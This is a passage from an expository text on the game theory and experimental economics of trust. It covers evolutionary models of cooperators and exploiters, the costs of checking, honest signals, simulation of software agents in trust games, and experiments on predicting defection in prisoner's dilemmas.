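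Harris finds that reciprocators can overcome this obstacle if cooperation brings large material benefits and information is cheap. If the benefits are modest or the preference for cooperation is strong, they cannot spread from a small initial share, however cheap the information becomes. In these cases, a higher price can even help them by delaying the point at which they start to overpay. Cheaper information therefore does not always help cooperation, at least among people who would overpay for it.

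Harris suggests that people may also give up opportunities by limiting whom they deal with, for example to people of their own class or religion, whose character they can guess more easily. From this he predicts that societies with a moderate level of cooperation will be more divided into identity groups than societies with a high or low level.

Exploiters do not survive in every model of this kind. Harris describes Joel Guttman's 2000 model of market transactions, in which players can monitor one another's types or moves under different arrangements. The population ends up either all reciprocators or all people who care only about their own payoff.

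### Simulating the trustee

Alice has a single borrower and must decide whether to check him. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this decision when the trustee is a software agent. The truster can pay to run the agent in a sandbox, which shows her exactly what it will do. The agent either cannot tell that it is being simulated or cannot react to it.

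Suppose Bob acts through such an agent and wants the loan described earlier. In thousands of dollars, Alice gains 20 if he honours her trust and loses 100 if he abuses it. Let d be the chance that he abuses it and c the cost of a simulation.

- If she lends without looking, she expects 20(1 − d) − 100d, or 20 − 120d.
- If she simulates and lends only to an honest agent, she expects 20(1 − d) − c.

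The two are equal when 100d = c, or d = c/100. If Bob abused her trust less often than this, she would never simulate him, so he would do better by always cheating. If he abused it more often, she would never lend without simulating him first, so he would do better by always being honest.

Bob gets 20 by being honest, whether or not Alice simulates him. If he cheats, he gets 100 when she lends blindly and nothing when she simulates. He is indifferent between honesty and cheating when she lends blindly 20 per cent of the time and simulates the other 80 per cent. This mixture and Bob's own mixture of honesty and cheating form an equilibrium in which Alice earns 20 − 1.2c and Bob earns 20.

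With c at 7, Bob cheats 7 per cent of the time and Alice earns 11.6. She would earn 20 if Bob were always honest and she always trusted him. Of the 8.4 difference, she spends 5.6 on simulations, loses about 1.7 by lending blindly when Bob cheats, and misses about 1.1 in profit when a simulation leads her to refuse. The 2023 paper's example uses a profit of 25 for each player and a gain of 150 from theft. At the same cost of 7, the truster simulates five times in six and earns 16.25, while the trustee again cheats 7 per cent of the time.

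Alice would not simulate more often if simulation became cheaper, because her 80 per cent rate depends only on Bob's payoffs. Halving the cost would instead halve how often Bob cheats. If a fine reduced Bob's gain from cheating from 100 to 50, Alice would simulate only 60 per cent of the time, but Bob would still cheat in 7 per cent of cases.

The trusting equilibrium disappears when c rises above about 16.7, because 20 − 1.2c is then negative. Alice does better by declining the loan, as she would if she could not simulate.

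At lower simulation costs, there is also an equilibrium without trust. If Alice thinks Bob is at least 65 per cent likely to cheat, a simulation costing 7 is not worth running because it would too rarely reveal an honest agent, so she declines without simulating him. Bob then gains nothing by being more honest, since she will never find out. A low simulation cost therefore makes trust possible, but trust also requires Alice and Bob to expect it of each other.

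Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation creates an equilibrium in which both players do better. But when one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also make both players worse off if they cooperate only because the simulated player can keep something private.

### What determines how much exploitation survives

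The models of Frank, Güth and colleagues, and Kovařík and colleagues differ in who checks and how behaviour changes. But when checks are perfect, the amount of exploitation in all three models equals the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents when the partner is an exploiter.

| Model | Cost of a useful check | Loss prevented | Share of exploiters, or chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1 | 4 | 25% |
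| Güth and colleagues, with cap payoffs and C = 1/60 | 1/30 | 1/3 | 10% |
| Kovařík and colleagues, with Bob's loan and c = 7 | 7 | 100 | 7% |

The formula implies that cheating should be rarer where a betrayal would hurt more, as long as checks cost the same. If a check costs 7 and Alice could lose 100, the rate of abuse is 7 per cent. If she could lose only 50, the rate is 14 per cent. People are therefore best protected when others can see that they have a good reason to check.

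### When the trustee leaves the decision to chance

A simulation is less informative if Bob's agent decides by chance. In their 2024 sequel, Kovařík and colleagues suppose that Alice can learn how likely the agent is to cheat but not what it will do this time. She can discover, for example, that it honours 99 loans in 100, but not whether it will honour hers.

In the basic trust game, this makes simulation useless. Suppose a simulation costs 2 and Bob starts with a completely honest agent. He can replace it with one that cheats 1 per cent of the time, since Alice will still lend at so small a risk. He can repeat this until the agent is honest only 85 per cent of the time, when Alice's expected profit of 2 from lending just covers the cost of the simulation. He can then go further, because she has already spent the 2 by the time she decides whether to lend. She will accept any agent that is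 honest at least five times in six. At exactly five in six, she expects no profit from the loan, so she loses the whole cost of the simulation.

Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to be honest, so Alice declines the loan. The same negative result holds in every game where the simulated agent can respond to what the simulator has done.

As with Hume's knave, Alice has no reason to refuse a partner over a small fault. Kovařík and colleagues therefore let her trust Bob partly, as an alternative to lending or refusing. She might register her business where taxes are higher but banks are more secure. Both players then get 10 if Bob is honest, while a dishonest Bob can take only 25 from her. Bob's agent cannot tell whether she has trusted it fully or partly.

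Alice now prefers full trust only if the agent is honest at least 75/85 (about 88 per cent) of the time. Below that, she switches to partial trust and Bob earns less, so he has a reason to stop at 88 per cent. At that level, Alice still expects a profit of about 5.9 from lending, which can pay for a simulation.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the agent that is honest 88 per cent of the time and occasionally submits one that always cheats. Alice sometimes simulates the agent and otherwise trusts it partly. At a simulation cost of 2, the payoffs imply that 8 per cent of Bob's agents always cheat and that Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time. She earns about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2. Counting both kinds of agent, Bob is dishonest almost 19 per cent of the time, far more than the 2 per cent expected at the same cost if Alice could predict his choice exactly. Both still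 earn more than they would without trust.

The partial option helps because it lets Alice respond in proportion to what she learns. Many real lenders can do the same by offering a smaller loan or asking for security. A person's or program's partly visible disposition should be more useful when partners can respond in such intermediate ways.

### Who should pay for the check?

In the trusting equilibrium where Alice can predict Bob's choice, Bob earns 20 as long as simulating him costs Alice less than about 16.7. He therefore gains a lot from bringing the cost below that level, but nothing from reducing it further. Alice gains 1.2 for every unit her cost falls.

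If a simulation costs 30, no lending takes place. Bob could promise to pay 14 towards each simulation, so that Alice pays only 16. She would then simulate 80 per cent of the time and earn 0.8, while he would pay 11.2 on average and keep 8.8. Both would gain, though Alice only slightly, and Bob would still cheat 16 per cent of the time.

A larger contribution would reduce cheating further. Each additional 1 that Bob pays towards a simulation costs him only 0.8 on average, because Alice doesn't always simulate, and is worth 1.2 to her. Both would therefore be better off if she offered him slightly better terms on the loan in return for a larger contribution. Under such a bargain, the trustee would pay most of the cost of checking, which is more than he would choose to pay without compensation.

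Bob probably can't reduce the cost of inspecting his agent to zero. Kovařík and colleagues point out that however simple he makes the agent and however much he pays Alice to inspect it, she will be tempted to do so less thoroughly to save effort or keep some of the money. If Bob's interests conflict with Alice's, he may instead raise the cost by withholding details of his agent or deliberately making it harder to understand.

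In the model of Güth and colleagues, people who never check can usually trust strangers safely because other people's checks have kept exploiters rare. This gives a community a reason to share the expense of checking, for instance by paying for an inspector or a court. But an inspector also has to be honest. Güth and colleagues cite work by Geoffrey Brennan, Güth and Kliemt showing that when judges are no more honest than anyone else, courts work properly only if enough of the population is honest.

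Alice cannot conclude that Bob is honest just because he pays to make himself easier to inspect. In the trusting equilibrium, an honest trustee and a cheat both average 20, so either would pay up to 20 to make the deal possible. A cheat would be willing to open his books because there is a one-in-five chance that Alice will lend without reading them. Bob's openness protects her only if she keeps checking often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

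## Can signs of trustworthiness stay hard to imitate?

Bob's willingness to open his books told Alice little, because opening them would have been no harder for a cheat. She would learn more from a sign that is easy for honest people to give and hard for everyone else. Robert Frank argues that human emotions provide such signs. But cheats can gain by copying any sign that wins trust, and several evolutionary models examine what happens when they try.

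### Feelings that bind and show

Frank's theory covers anger as well as the guilt that keeps people from cheating. Collins explains that anger makes a person punish someone who has cheated her, even when doing so leaves her worse off. People who expect this have a reason not to cheat her.

Such commitments benefit her only if other people know about them. In *The Face Of Emotion*, the psychologist Lawrence Ian Reed says that observers clearly gain from reading a face, because they can predict what its owner will do next, but that the owner's gain is harder to see. His answer, which he credits to Frank, Jack Hirshleifer and Thomas Schelling, is that an expression can show a commitment. If Rose's face shows that betraying Bill would make her miserable, Bill can safely cooperate with her, and she gains from a feeling that would otherwise only cost her money.

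Facial signs of trustworthiness work only if people cannot easily control their faces. If someone could blush at will, or stop herself from blushing, others could learn nothing from whether she blushed.

Frank (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, relates his view to a thought experiment from biology. If people with green beards tend to help others who have them, their altruism could survive competition because the help goes to fellow altruists. Frank accepts a demanding test for his own theory, which is that economists may credit people with tastes beyond narrow self-interest only if they can plausibly show that these tastes do not hold people back in the competition for resources. He was replying to Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, whose article of the same name (2005) describes laboratory experiments in which selfish people earned more than conditional cooperators.

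Green-bearded altruists are vulnerable to selfish people who also have green beards. Frank's theory therefore depends on how hard it is for a selfish person to have the beard.

### What an honest sign has to cost

Suppose a share r of the population shows a sign, cooperates with anyone else who shows it and defects against the rest. Everyone else is an exploiter. With the cap payoffs, a cooperator who shows the sign gets 2/3 instead of 1/3 whenever she meets another cooperator, so the sign is worth r/3 to her per meeting. An exploiter who copies the sign gets 1 instead of 1/3 from each cooperator he meets, so copying it is worth 2r/3 to him per meeting.

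The sign stays reliable if displaying it lowers a cooperator's payoff by less than r/3 and an exploiter's by more than 2r/3. In general, displaying a reliable sign must lower an exploiter's payoff by more than he would gain from being trusted, and a cooperator's by less than she would gain.

A sign of trustworthiness has to cost exploiters more than cooperators, because exploiters gain more from being trusted and will therefore spend more to appear trustworthy. An honest Bob gains $20,000 from Alice's loan, and a dishonest Bob gains $100,000. If Bob could impress Alice by spending $30,000 on grand offices, only a dishonest Bob would think it worthwhile. To keep out dishonest borrowers without putting off honest ones, the sign would have to cost a dishonest borrower more than $100,000 and an honest borrower less than $20,000.

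Emotional expressions might meet this condition, because a person who feels warmly towards her partner can look warm with almost no effort, while an exploiter has to practise. The cooperator's half of the condition is then easy to satisfy, and the exploiter's half depends on how hard the expression is to fake.

The condition for deterring exploiters becomes harder to meet as cooperators become more common. Faking must reduce an exploiter's payoff by more than about 0.07 per meeting when cooperators are a tenth of the population, and by more than 0.6 when they are nine-tenths. In Gauthier's inequality, by contrast, a larger share of cooperators makes cooperation easier to sustain. His inequality can hold even if some deception succeeds, as long as cooperators earn more on average, whereas an honest sign has to make deception unprofitable for every exploiter. A sign that was honest while cooperators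 were rare may therefore attract imitators once they are common.

### The secret handshake

A sign can help cooperators for a while even if giving it doesn't lower the sender's payoff. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, imagines a mutant that gives a new signal and looks for the same signal in others. Wiseman and Yilankaya call this a "secret handshake". In a prisoner's dilemma with the cap payoffs, everybody in the population defects at first and earns 1/3.

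1. A few mutants appear who give the signal, cooperate with anyone who returns it and defect against everyone else. They earn 1/3 from ordinary defectors and 2/3 from one another. If they make up a share r of the population, they average 1/3 + r/3, so they spread.
2. Once most people give the signal and cooperate, a second mutant appears who gives the signal and defects. He gets 1 from each cooperator, who gets nothing from him.
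3. In every meeting with someone who gives the signal, this imitator earns 1/3 more than a sincere signaller would. Imitators therefore replace the cooperators, and everybody defects again.
4. The old signal no longer means anything, but a new group can start again with a different one.

Robson's own result is more favourable to cooperation because it concerns games with more than one evolutionarily stable strategy. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator paid 1/2 instead of 1. Defecting would still be the best response to a defector, but cooperating would now be the best response to a cooperator. The handshake would let cooperators spread through a population of defectors as before. An imitator who then gave the signal and defected would get 1/2 instead of the 2/3 from cooperating, so such imitators could not spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy,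 so a handshake can establish cooperation only temporarily.

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) study the resulting cycle. Giving the signal reduces their mutants' payoffs. With the cap payoffs, a reduction of 0.01 would mean that the first cooperators gain only once they exceed 3 per cent of the population. It would also give defectors a reason to drop the signal when it no longer brings them any trust.

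An earlier version of *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* (2001) finds that as mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. When mutations are rare, each takeover is quick compared with the wait for the next useful mutant. Cooperation lasts until an imitator appears, and defection lasts until a new handshake appears. If these two waits are about equally long, the population spends about half its time in each state. The published version claims only that cooperation occurs for some positive fraction of the time.

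Wiseman and Yilankaya also simulated populations with more frequent mutations, and found that cooperation could last for long periods. It did better when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection, and when exploiting a cooperator yielded little more than cooperating with one. In some cases, however, raising the payoff from exploitation increased cooperation.

These cycles support a modest version of Frank's view, that cooperators can often recognise one another although no single sign works forever. The full version needs a lasting sign, and arbitrary signals do not last because nothing connects them to the disposition of the person giving them.

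### When partners can see preferences

Another group of models studies preferences themselves rather than signals of them. As in the trust model of Güth and colleagues, people act on their preferences, and material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, point out that it nearly always relies on people at least partly seeing one another's preferences. They quote a warning by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson: "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible".

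In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined how much depends on this assumption. In their model, each player sees the partner's preferences with probability p and otherwise learns nothing about them. A player does not know whether the partner has seen hers. Any preference over the game's outcomes, including a taste for cooperating, can arise by mutation. An outcome is stable if no small group of mutants can do better than the existing population.

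If p is 0, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that everybody defects. If p is 1, or close enough to 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in a prisoner's dilemma with the cap payoffs means that both players cooperate.

Universal defection fails the test for the same reason as in the secret handshake, except that the preference itself is now the signal. Suppose p is only 0.1, and a few mutants appear who cooperate when they recognise one of their own kind and otherwise defect. Against ordinary defectors they earn 1/3, as everyone does. When two mutants meet, each loses 1/3 by cooperating a tenth of the time and gains 2/3 from the other's cooperation a tenth of the time. They average about 0.37 in these meetings, so they spread.

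However, Heller and Mohlin extend the model and show that in games like the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is not stable for any p below 1, even if deception would always do the deceiver more harm than good. A simplified version of the problem shows why.

Suppose that everybody cooperates and Rose strictly prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one. She will still prefer to cooperate with someone who defects very rarely, say once in a hundred meetings. This person is Hume's knave again. He earns slightly more than Rose does, so his type spreads even though she can see exactly what he is like.

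To stop him, Rose would need a hair-trigger preference. She would have to be indifferent between cooperating with and defecting against a partner who is certain to cooperate, and prefer to defect against anyone who might not. This works well if she can read every partner. But if some partners are unreadable, even a few occasional defectors in the population create a small chance that an unreadable partner will defect. That chance is enough to make Rose, and everyone with her preference, defect against all the partners they cannot read.

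For the prisoner's dilemma, the results fit together as follows.

| Chance of seeing a partner's preferences (p) | Is universal cooperation stable? | Is universal defection stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes |
| Between 0 and 1 | No | No |
| 1 | Yes, if deception is expensive enough | No |

The middle row describes translucent people. Heller and Mohlin find that mixed populations are not stable in this case either, because some group of mutants can always disturb whatever mixture of types exists. Since the model has no stable state, we cannot use it to predict how much cooperation to expect, but this does not mean that translucent cooperators die out. Heller and Mohlin suggest that a weaker definition of stability or an explicit account of change over time may be more useful here.

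Frank's model of scrutiny, by contrast, settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and exploiters. It allows only those two types, so it excludes someone who defects once in a hundred meetings. Allowing every possible preference is a more severe test, perhaps too severe, since people may be unable to acquire such a precise disposition.

### When the ability to deceive also evolves

In the model just described, p is fixed. In Heller and Mohlin's main model, exploiters can influence it. Each person has both a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication, and evolution selects the two together. Higher levels take more resources, either energy for the brain or time spent learning to manipulate people instead of learning other things.

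When two people with different levels of sophistication meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If he succeeds, he sees her preferences perfectly and can make her believe whatever he likes about what he will do. If he fails, or if their levels are equal, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.

Heller and Mohlin show that, apart from special games in which some payoffs coincide, every stable population behaves efficiently. In the prisoner's dilemma, this again means universal cooperation. Whether such a population is stable depends on a simple comparison. Suppose everyone is at the lowest level and cooperates, and a mutant at a higher level enters. It costs him k to be at this level, and he deceives a partner with probability q. When he fails, he can simply cooperate like everyone else. When he succeeds,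 he defects and earns an extra g, where g is the gain from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with her. He does no better than the others if qg ≤ k, or

g ≤ k/q.

Cooperation is stable if this holds at every level of sophistication. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest value of k/q the effective cost of deception.

With the cap payoffs, g is 1/3. Suppose a moderately skilled liar's skill costs him 0.10 and he fools a quarter of his partners. His effective cost is 0.40, so deception leaves him worse off. If a better liar's skill costs 0.18 and he fools 60 per cent, his effective cost is only 0.30, and he can invade. Cooperation is therefore secure only if the lowest effective cost available to any liar is above 1/3. Even a liar who could fool everybody could not invade if his skill cost more than that.

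This is a slightly different form of the condition for an honest sign. An exploiter who copied the sign gained 2/3 from each cooperator he deceived, because people who recognised him defected against him. Heller and Mohlin's deceiver instead cooperates whenever he cannot deceive, so successful deception brings him only 1/3 more than honest cooperation. Like the selective deceiver used in reply to Gauthier, he gains nothing from being dishonest with partners he cannot fool.

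Because the mutant enters a population in which everyone cooperates, the comparison does not include the payoff from mutual defection or the share of cooperators. If the payoff is 0.9 for mutual cooperation and 1 for exploitation, an effective cost of 0.1 is enough. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 0.6, the effective cost must be at least 0.4.

In the stable state, everybody has the lowest level of sophistication and nobody deceives anyone. People there might conclude that their neighbours are incapable of deceit, when it is only too demanding to be worthwhile. If deceit became easier, their experience of honest partners would not protect them.

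The incumbents in Heller and Mohlin's proof have the hair-trigger preference described above, which works because they can fully read every partner who does not deceive them. If players sometimes learn nothing about a partner who is not deceiving them, universal cooperation is unstable, as the table shows. The result therefore supports Frank only where people are fully readable except when they deceive successfully. Frank's own claim requires only that emotional signs be informative, not that they reveal everything.

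### What if deception is too cheap?

Heller and Mohlin's model of the prisoner's dilemma has no stable population when the effective cost of deception is below the gain from defecting. They conjecture that the population would move back and forth forever between two extremes, but leave the proof to later work. At one extreme, almost everybody is naive and cooperates, while at the other, people with different levels of sophistication coexist and often fail to cooperate. This resembles the cycle of handshakes and imitators, with skill at deception in place of a copied signal.

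A contest between liars and their victims can be stable in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Heller and Mohlin give the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which the winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. Suppose people must give up 1 point to reach the second level of sophistication, where they always outwit those at the first. A population can then be stable with nearly everyone at the second level. These people tie with one another on average, so they end up about 1 point down. The few people at the first level keep the point but lose almost every game, so they do equally badly.

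In the prisoner's dilemma, mutants who cooperate with their own kind can break up such a population, because they can gain from cooperating. The possibility of cooperation therefore limits how much people can keep wasting in such a contest, although it does not prevent the contest from starting.

### Cooperators who become harder to fool

So far, a player's preferences concern only what each side does. Gauthier's constrained maximizer also cares what kind of person she is dealing with. Heller and Mohlin extend their model to let preferences depend on the partner's type.

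Cooperation can now survive even if naive people are easy to deceive, provided cooperators are not naive. Suppose reaching the second level costs 0.1 and people there fool half of those at the first. The effective cost of deceiving a naive person is then 0.2, so a population of naive cooperators would not last. Suppose reaching the third level costs another 0.1, but people there fool only a quarter of those at the second. The effective cost of deceiving someone at the second level is then 0.4, which is more than 1/3. If still higher levels do not lower this effective cost, a population of second-level cooperators can be stable. Each person earns about 0.57, compared with 0.67 without deception and 0.33 if everybody defected.

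Nobody in this population is lying, so everyone is tempted to save 0.1 by being less sophisticated. Cooperators can prevent this by defecting against anyone at a lower level, who then gets at most 1/3. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators stopped the drift towards unconditional cooperation in a similar way, and the same moral objection applies.

This extension comes closest to Frank's picture of cooperators who stay recognisable by keeping ahead of their imitators. But type-dependent preferences can support other outcomes just as well, such as a pointless custom that a community enforces through punishment. Heller and Mohlin cite Florian Herold and Christoph Kuzmics, who showed that if everyone can see everyone's type, almost any behaviour can be stable as long as it gives each player a higher payoff than she could get while others were punishing her.

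### Is a blush different from a handshake?

Frank could reply that a blush is unlike a handshake, which a person can learn without changing her character. If a blush comes from guilt, and guilt also keeps her from cheating, then she cannot have the sign without the disposition. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, study a setting in which this is true because players can identify how an opponent will behave before they play. They also assume that players copy existing strategies more often than they invent new ones. A strategy then prevails in the long run if it beats every other in pairwise contests.

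The strategy of cooperating with one's own kind and defecting against everyone else does well by this standard. With the cap payoffs and perfect recognition, it earns more than both exploiters and unconditional cooperators, whatever the mix of strategies in the population. An exploiter cannot imitate it, because others see what he will do, not just how he looks.

Real emotional signs are harder to fake than a handshake but easier to fake than a visible strategy, and the theoretical models do not settle how hard. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya assume a probability that people can see one another's preferences. Heller and Mohlin explain how the disadvantages of deception can continue to outweigh its benefits, but they too assume that preferences are visible unless people hide them. Neither model explains why guilt should show on the face, which is the part of Frank's theory that most needs support.

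Heller and Mohlin also treat the ability to lie and the ability to detect lies as a single skill. They defend this as a reasonable approximation, since both require an understanding of other minds. But it excludes people who lie very well and read others badly, whom Frank's cooperators have most reason to fear. In other respects the model favours deceivers. Their victims believe any story, however unlikely, and deceivers always know whether they have succeeded. Heller and Mohlin expect that cooperation would remain stable if deception were less powerful.

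The philosopher and evolutionary researcher Jonathan Goodman (2023) is more pessimistic. He argues that free riding and mimicry call for revising theories that explain cooperation by people's concern for others, and he links the problem to the human capacity for innovation. People can invent new ways of seeming cooperative within a lifetime, while facial muscles change over many generations. People may learn to fake an expression that was once too hard to fake, especially when the stakes are high enough to make practice worthwhile.

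Past conduct may be harder to imitate than a facial expression. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, model two large groups whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each person plays twice, once when young in one group and once when old in the other. A known share of each group is honest and cooperates with everyone except those who have openly betrayed a cooperating partner.

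A clean record meets the condition for an honest sign in one respect, because an honest person gives up nothing to keep one, while an exploiter has to give up the profit from betraying a cooperator. With the cap payoffs, an exploiter who cooperates with an honest partner when young gives up 1/3. But if his clean record then leads an honest partner to cooperate with him when he is old, he can betray her and get 1 instead of the 1/3 he would have got with a bad record. The record therefore deters him from cheating when young but gives his last partner no assurance. To protect her, a sign would have to show what he will do when he no longer needs a good reputation.

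## How well do people tell cooperators from exploiters?

A stranger may have no record for Rose to check, so she must judge him by his face, his manner and what he says. With the cap payoffs, she must judge strangers correctly more than two-thirds of the time for conditional cooperation to be worthwhile, and 75 per cent of the time if only half of them cooperate. Psychologists and economists have been measuring how well people do this since the early 1990s. In the usual experiment, strangers meet, play a one-off prisoner's dilemma and predict each other's choices. Many of these experiments use payoffs in the same proportions as the caps, so their results are easy to compare with the theory.

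### Half an hour of conversation

Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known experiment, reported in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Ninety-nine students met in groups of three and talked for 30 minutes. They knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and they could make non-binding promises to cooperate. Each student then went to a separate room, chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would do. In each pairing, a student earned $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector.

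A companion paper, Frank, Gilovich and Regan's *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), explains how they kept the choices secret. Each player received a single payment that combined the earnings from both games with a random amount. Nobody could work out from the total what either partner had done, so a player who intended to cheat had good reason to seem friendly beforehand and did not need to fear discovery.

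The students cooperated in 74 per cent of their 198 choices. They were right in 81 per cent of their predictions of cooperation and 57 per cent of their predictions of defection. Random predictions would have been right 74 and 26 per cent of the time, respectively. It follows from these figures that the students expected cooperation from about 89 per cent of the people who cooperated with them and about 60 per cent of those who did not.

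### Why the share of correct guesses misleads

Overall, 76 per cent of the predictions were right, but someone who predicted cooperation every time would have been right 74 per cent of the time. When most people cooperate, a judge can score well by trusting everyone, without any ability to tell cooperators from exploiters.

The opposite mistake is to treat any accuracy above 50 per cent as skill. If a share r of people cooperate and a judge predicts cooperation a share g of the time, guesses unrelated to the individual will be right in rg + (1 − r)(1 − g) of cases. The students predicted cooperation 81 per cent of the time, so they would have been right about 65 per cent of the time by chance. Their accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than that, but only 2 or 3 points higher than if they had predicted that everyone would cooperate.

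Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, use an odds ratio to avoid this difficulty. They take the odds that a judge predicts cooperation from someone who will cooperate, and divide them by the odds that she predicts it from someone who will defect. A ratio of 1 means her predictions are unrelated to what people do. In the 1993 experiment, the odds were about 8 to 1 for cooperators and 1.5 to 1 for defectors, so the ratio was about 5.5.

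### Repeating the experiment

The economist Jeannette Brosig ran a similar experiment in Germany in 2002, in which players talked in pairs for ten minutes at a time. Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues ran another in 2012. Sparks and colleagues added three of their own, reanalysed Brosig's data and combined all six experiments, with nearly 1,400 predictions in total. They corrected for dependence between predictions made by the same person or within the same group.

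| Experiment | Players | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.6 (1.7 to 4.0) |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.7) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.2 (1.0 to 4.6) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.0 (1.7 to 9.5) |
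| All six combined | | | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.6) |

The combined result is better than chance, but the individual results vary more than luck can easily explain. Sparks and colleagues found no sign of skill in their first experiment, which had the largest groups, and tentatively suggest that when more people share a conversation, they have less information for judging each other. In their third experiment, players knew that their decisions would be revealed, but leaving it out lowers the combined ratio only slightly, to 2.0.

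Some players already knew each other, but this did not consistently help them predict each other's choices. In Brosig's data, the few acquainted players predicted each other perfectly. In the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues, acquainted players were right 70 per cent of the time, below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance.

In all six experiments, the analysis leaves out people who openly said they would defect. Their partners always believed them, which takes no insight, so including them would exaggerate how well people predict others' choices.

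Some of the measured skill may come from knowing how groups of people behave on average. In the experiments that Frank and colleagues describe in the companion paper, men were about 24 percentage points more likely to defect than women, after allowing for their subject and year of study. If 30 per cent of women and 54 per cent of men defected, a judge who trusted every woman and no man would achieve an odds ratio of about 2.7, higher than the combined result of the six experiments. The judge would do this without noticing anything about anyone's character, and would trust every woman who defected.

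### When nobody expects a game

Players who know a prisoner's dilemma is coming can discuss it, ask for promises and watch how others respond. But in ordinary life, people often form an impression of someone long before they have to decide whether to trust them. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, therefore kept the game secret until the conversation was over.

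In a study of small talk, 105 students at an American university talked for ten minutes in groups of three strangers of the same sex. Each student then received $3 for each of the other two and could either keep it or give it to that person, in which case the experimenters doubled it. These are the cap payoffs multiplied by nine. The students then guessed what the others had done and earned $1 for each correct guess.

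Players cooperated in two-thirds of their decisions. They were right in 109 of their 206 guesses about how others had treated them, close to the 108 expected by chance. If they had predicted cooperation every time, 136 guesses would have been right. They expected cooperation from about 58 per cent of cooperators and 57 per cent of defectors, as estimated from the published totals.

The judges also did not agree with one another more often than chance would predict. Six people guessed each decision: the player it affected, the third member of the group and four others who watched a video of the conversation. If defectors had shown an obvious sign that the judges merely misread, the judges should have made the same mistakes.

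In an earlier experiment, David DeSteno and colleagues found that strangers predicted each other's behaviour in an unannounced game better after talking face to face than after chatting online. People who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, and touched their hands or face gave less money to their partners. Players also expected less from a robot that made these gestures. Manson and colleagues used DeSteno's instructions to count the same four gestures in their own videos, but found no link to defection.

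The results may understate players' skill, because players made their own decisions before guessing their partners'. Their guesses matched their own decisions 87 per cent of the time. Someone who has just kept the money may prefer to think that her partner did the same. Reed and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for predictions first.

### Faces and short videos

Watching a conversation might be easier than taking part in it, because an observer doesn't have to think of something to say. Manson and colleagues had 70 viewers each watch a conversation without knowing that a game had followed. These viewers guessed 228 of 409 decisions correctly, compared with about 210 expected by chance, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Only viewers watching people of the opposite sex did clearly better than chance, which the researchers had not predicted.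 Another 35 viewers, who knew about the game before they watched, did no better than chance.

Photographs contain much less information. Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys (2013), in *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection*, showed people photographs of strangers who had played a trust game. They concluded that people have some ability to read trustworthiness from a face, that doing so takes no effort, and that intelligent people are no better at it than others. People judged less accurately when the pictures included hair and clothing, although most preferred to decide from such pictures.

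Jaeger and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea in *Can People Detect the Trustworthiness of Strangers Based on Their Facial Appearance?* About 400 students either decided whom to trust or predicted who was trustworthy, and were paid according to how well they did. Neither the decisions nor the predictions were related to how the people in the photographs had behaved, and cropping the pictures made no difference. Because this was a direct test of the earlier result with money at stake, the failure to replicate it makes it hard to rely on any ability to judge character from a photograph of a face.

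Vogt, Efferson and Fehr (2013) asked in the title of their study of strategic behaviour whether we can "see inside" other people, and Sparks and colleagues answered yes in the title of theirs. Their evidence is compatible because they studied different situations. Sparks and colleagues note that people seem to predict less well from video than in person, and less well when the game comes as a surprise, and they cite Vogt and colleagues as an example. Their own positive answer applies to people who have talked to each other about a game they are about to play.

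### Lies for larger stakes

Players in laboratory games gain only a few dollars by cheating, which may be too little to make them nervous. Television game shows offer far more. In one format, two finalists who have built up a prize together talk, and then each secretly chooses to share or grab it. If both share, they split the prize. If only one grabs, he takes everything, and if both grab, they get nothing. This differs slightly from a prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose partner grabs gets nothing whichever option she chooses.

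In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) showed subjects recordings of a Dutch game show and asked how likely each contestant was to share rather than grab. On average, subjects rated the contestants who shared only 7 percentage points more likely to do so than those who grabbed. They correctly expected more sharing from women and from people who volunteered a promise. They could also tell truth from lies to some extent when the host asked a contestant directly what she intended to do.

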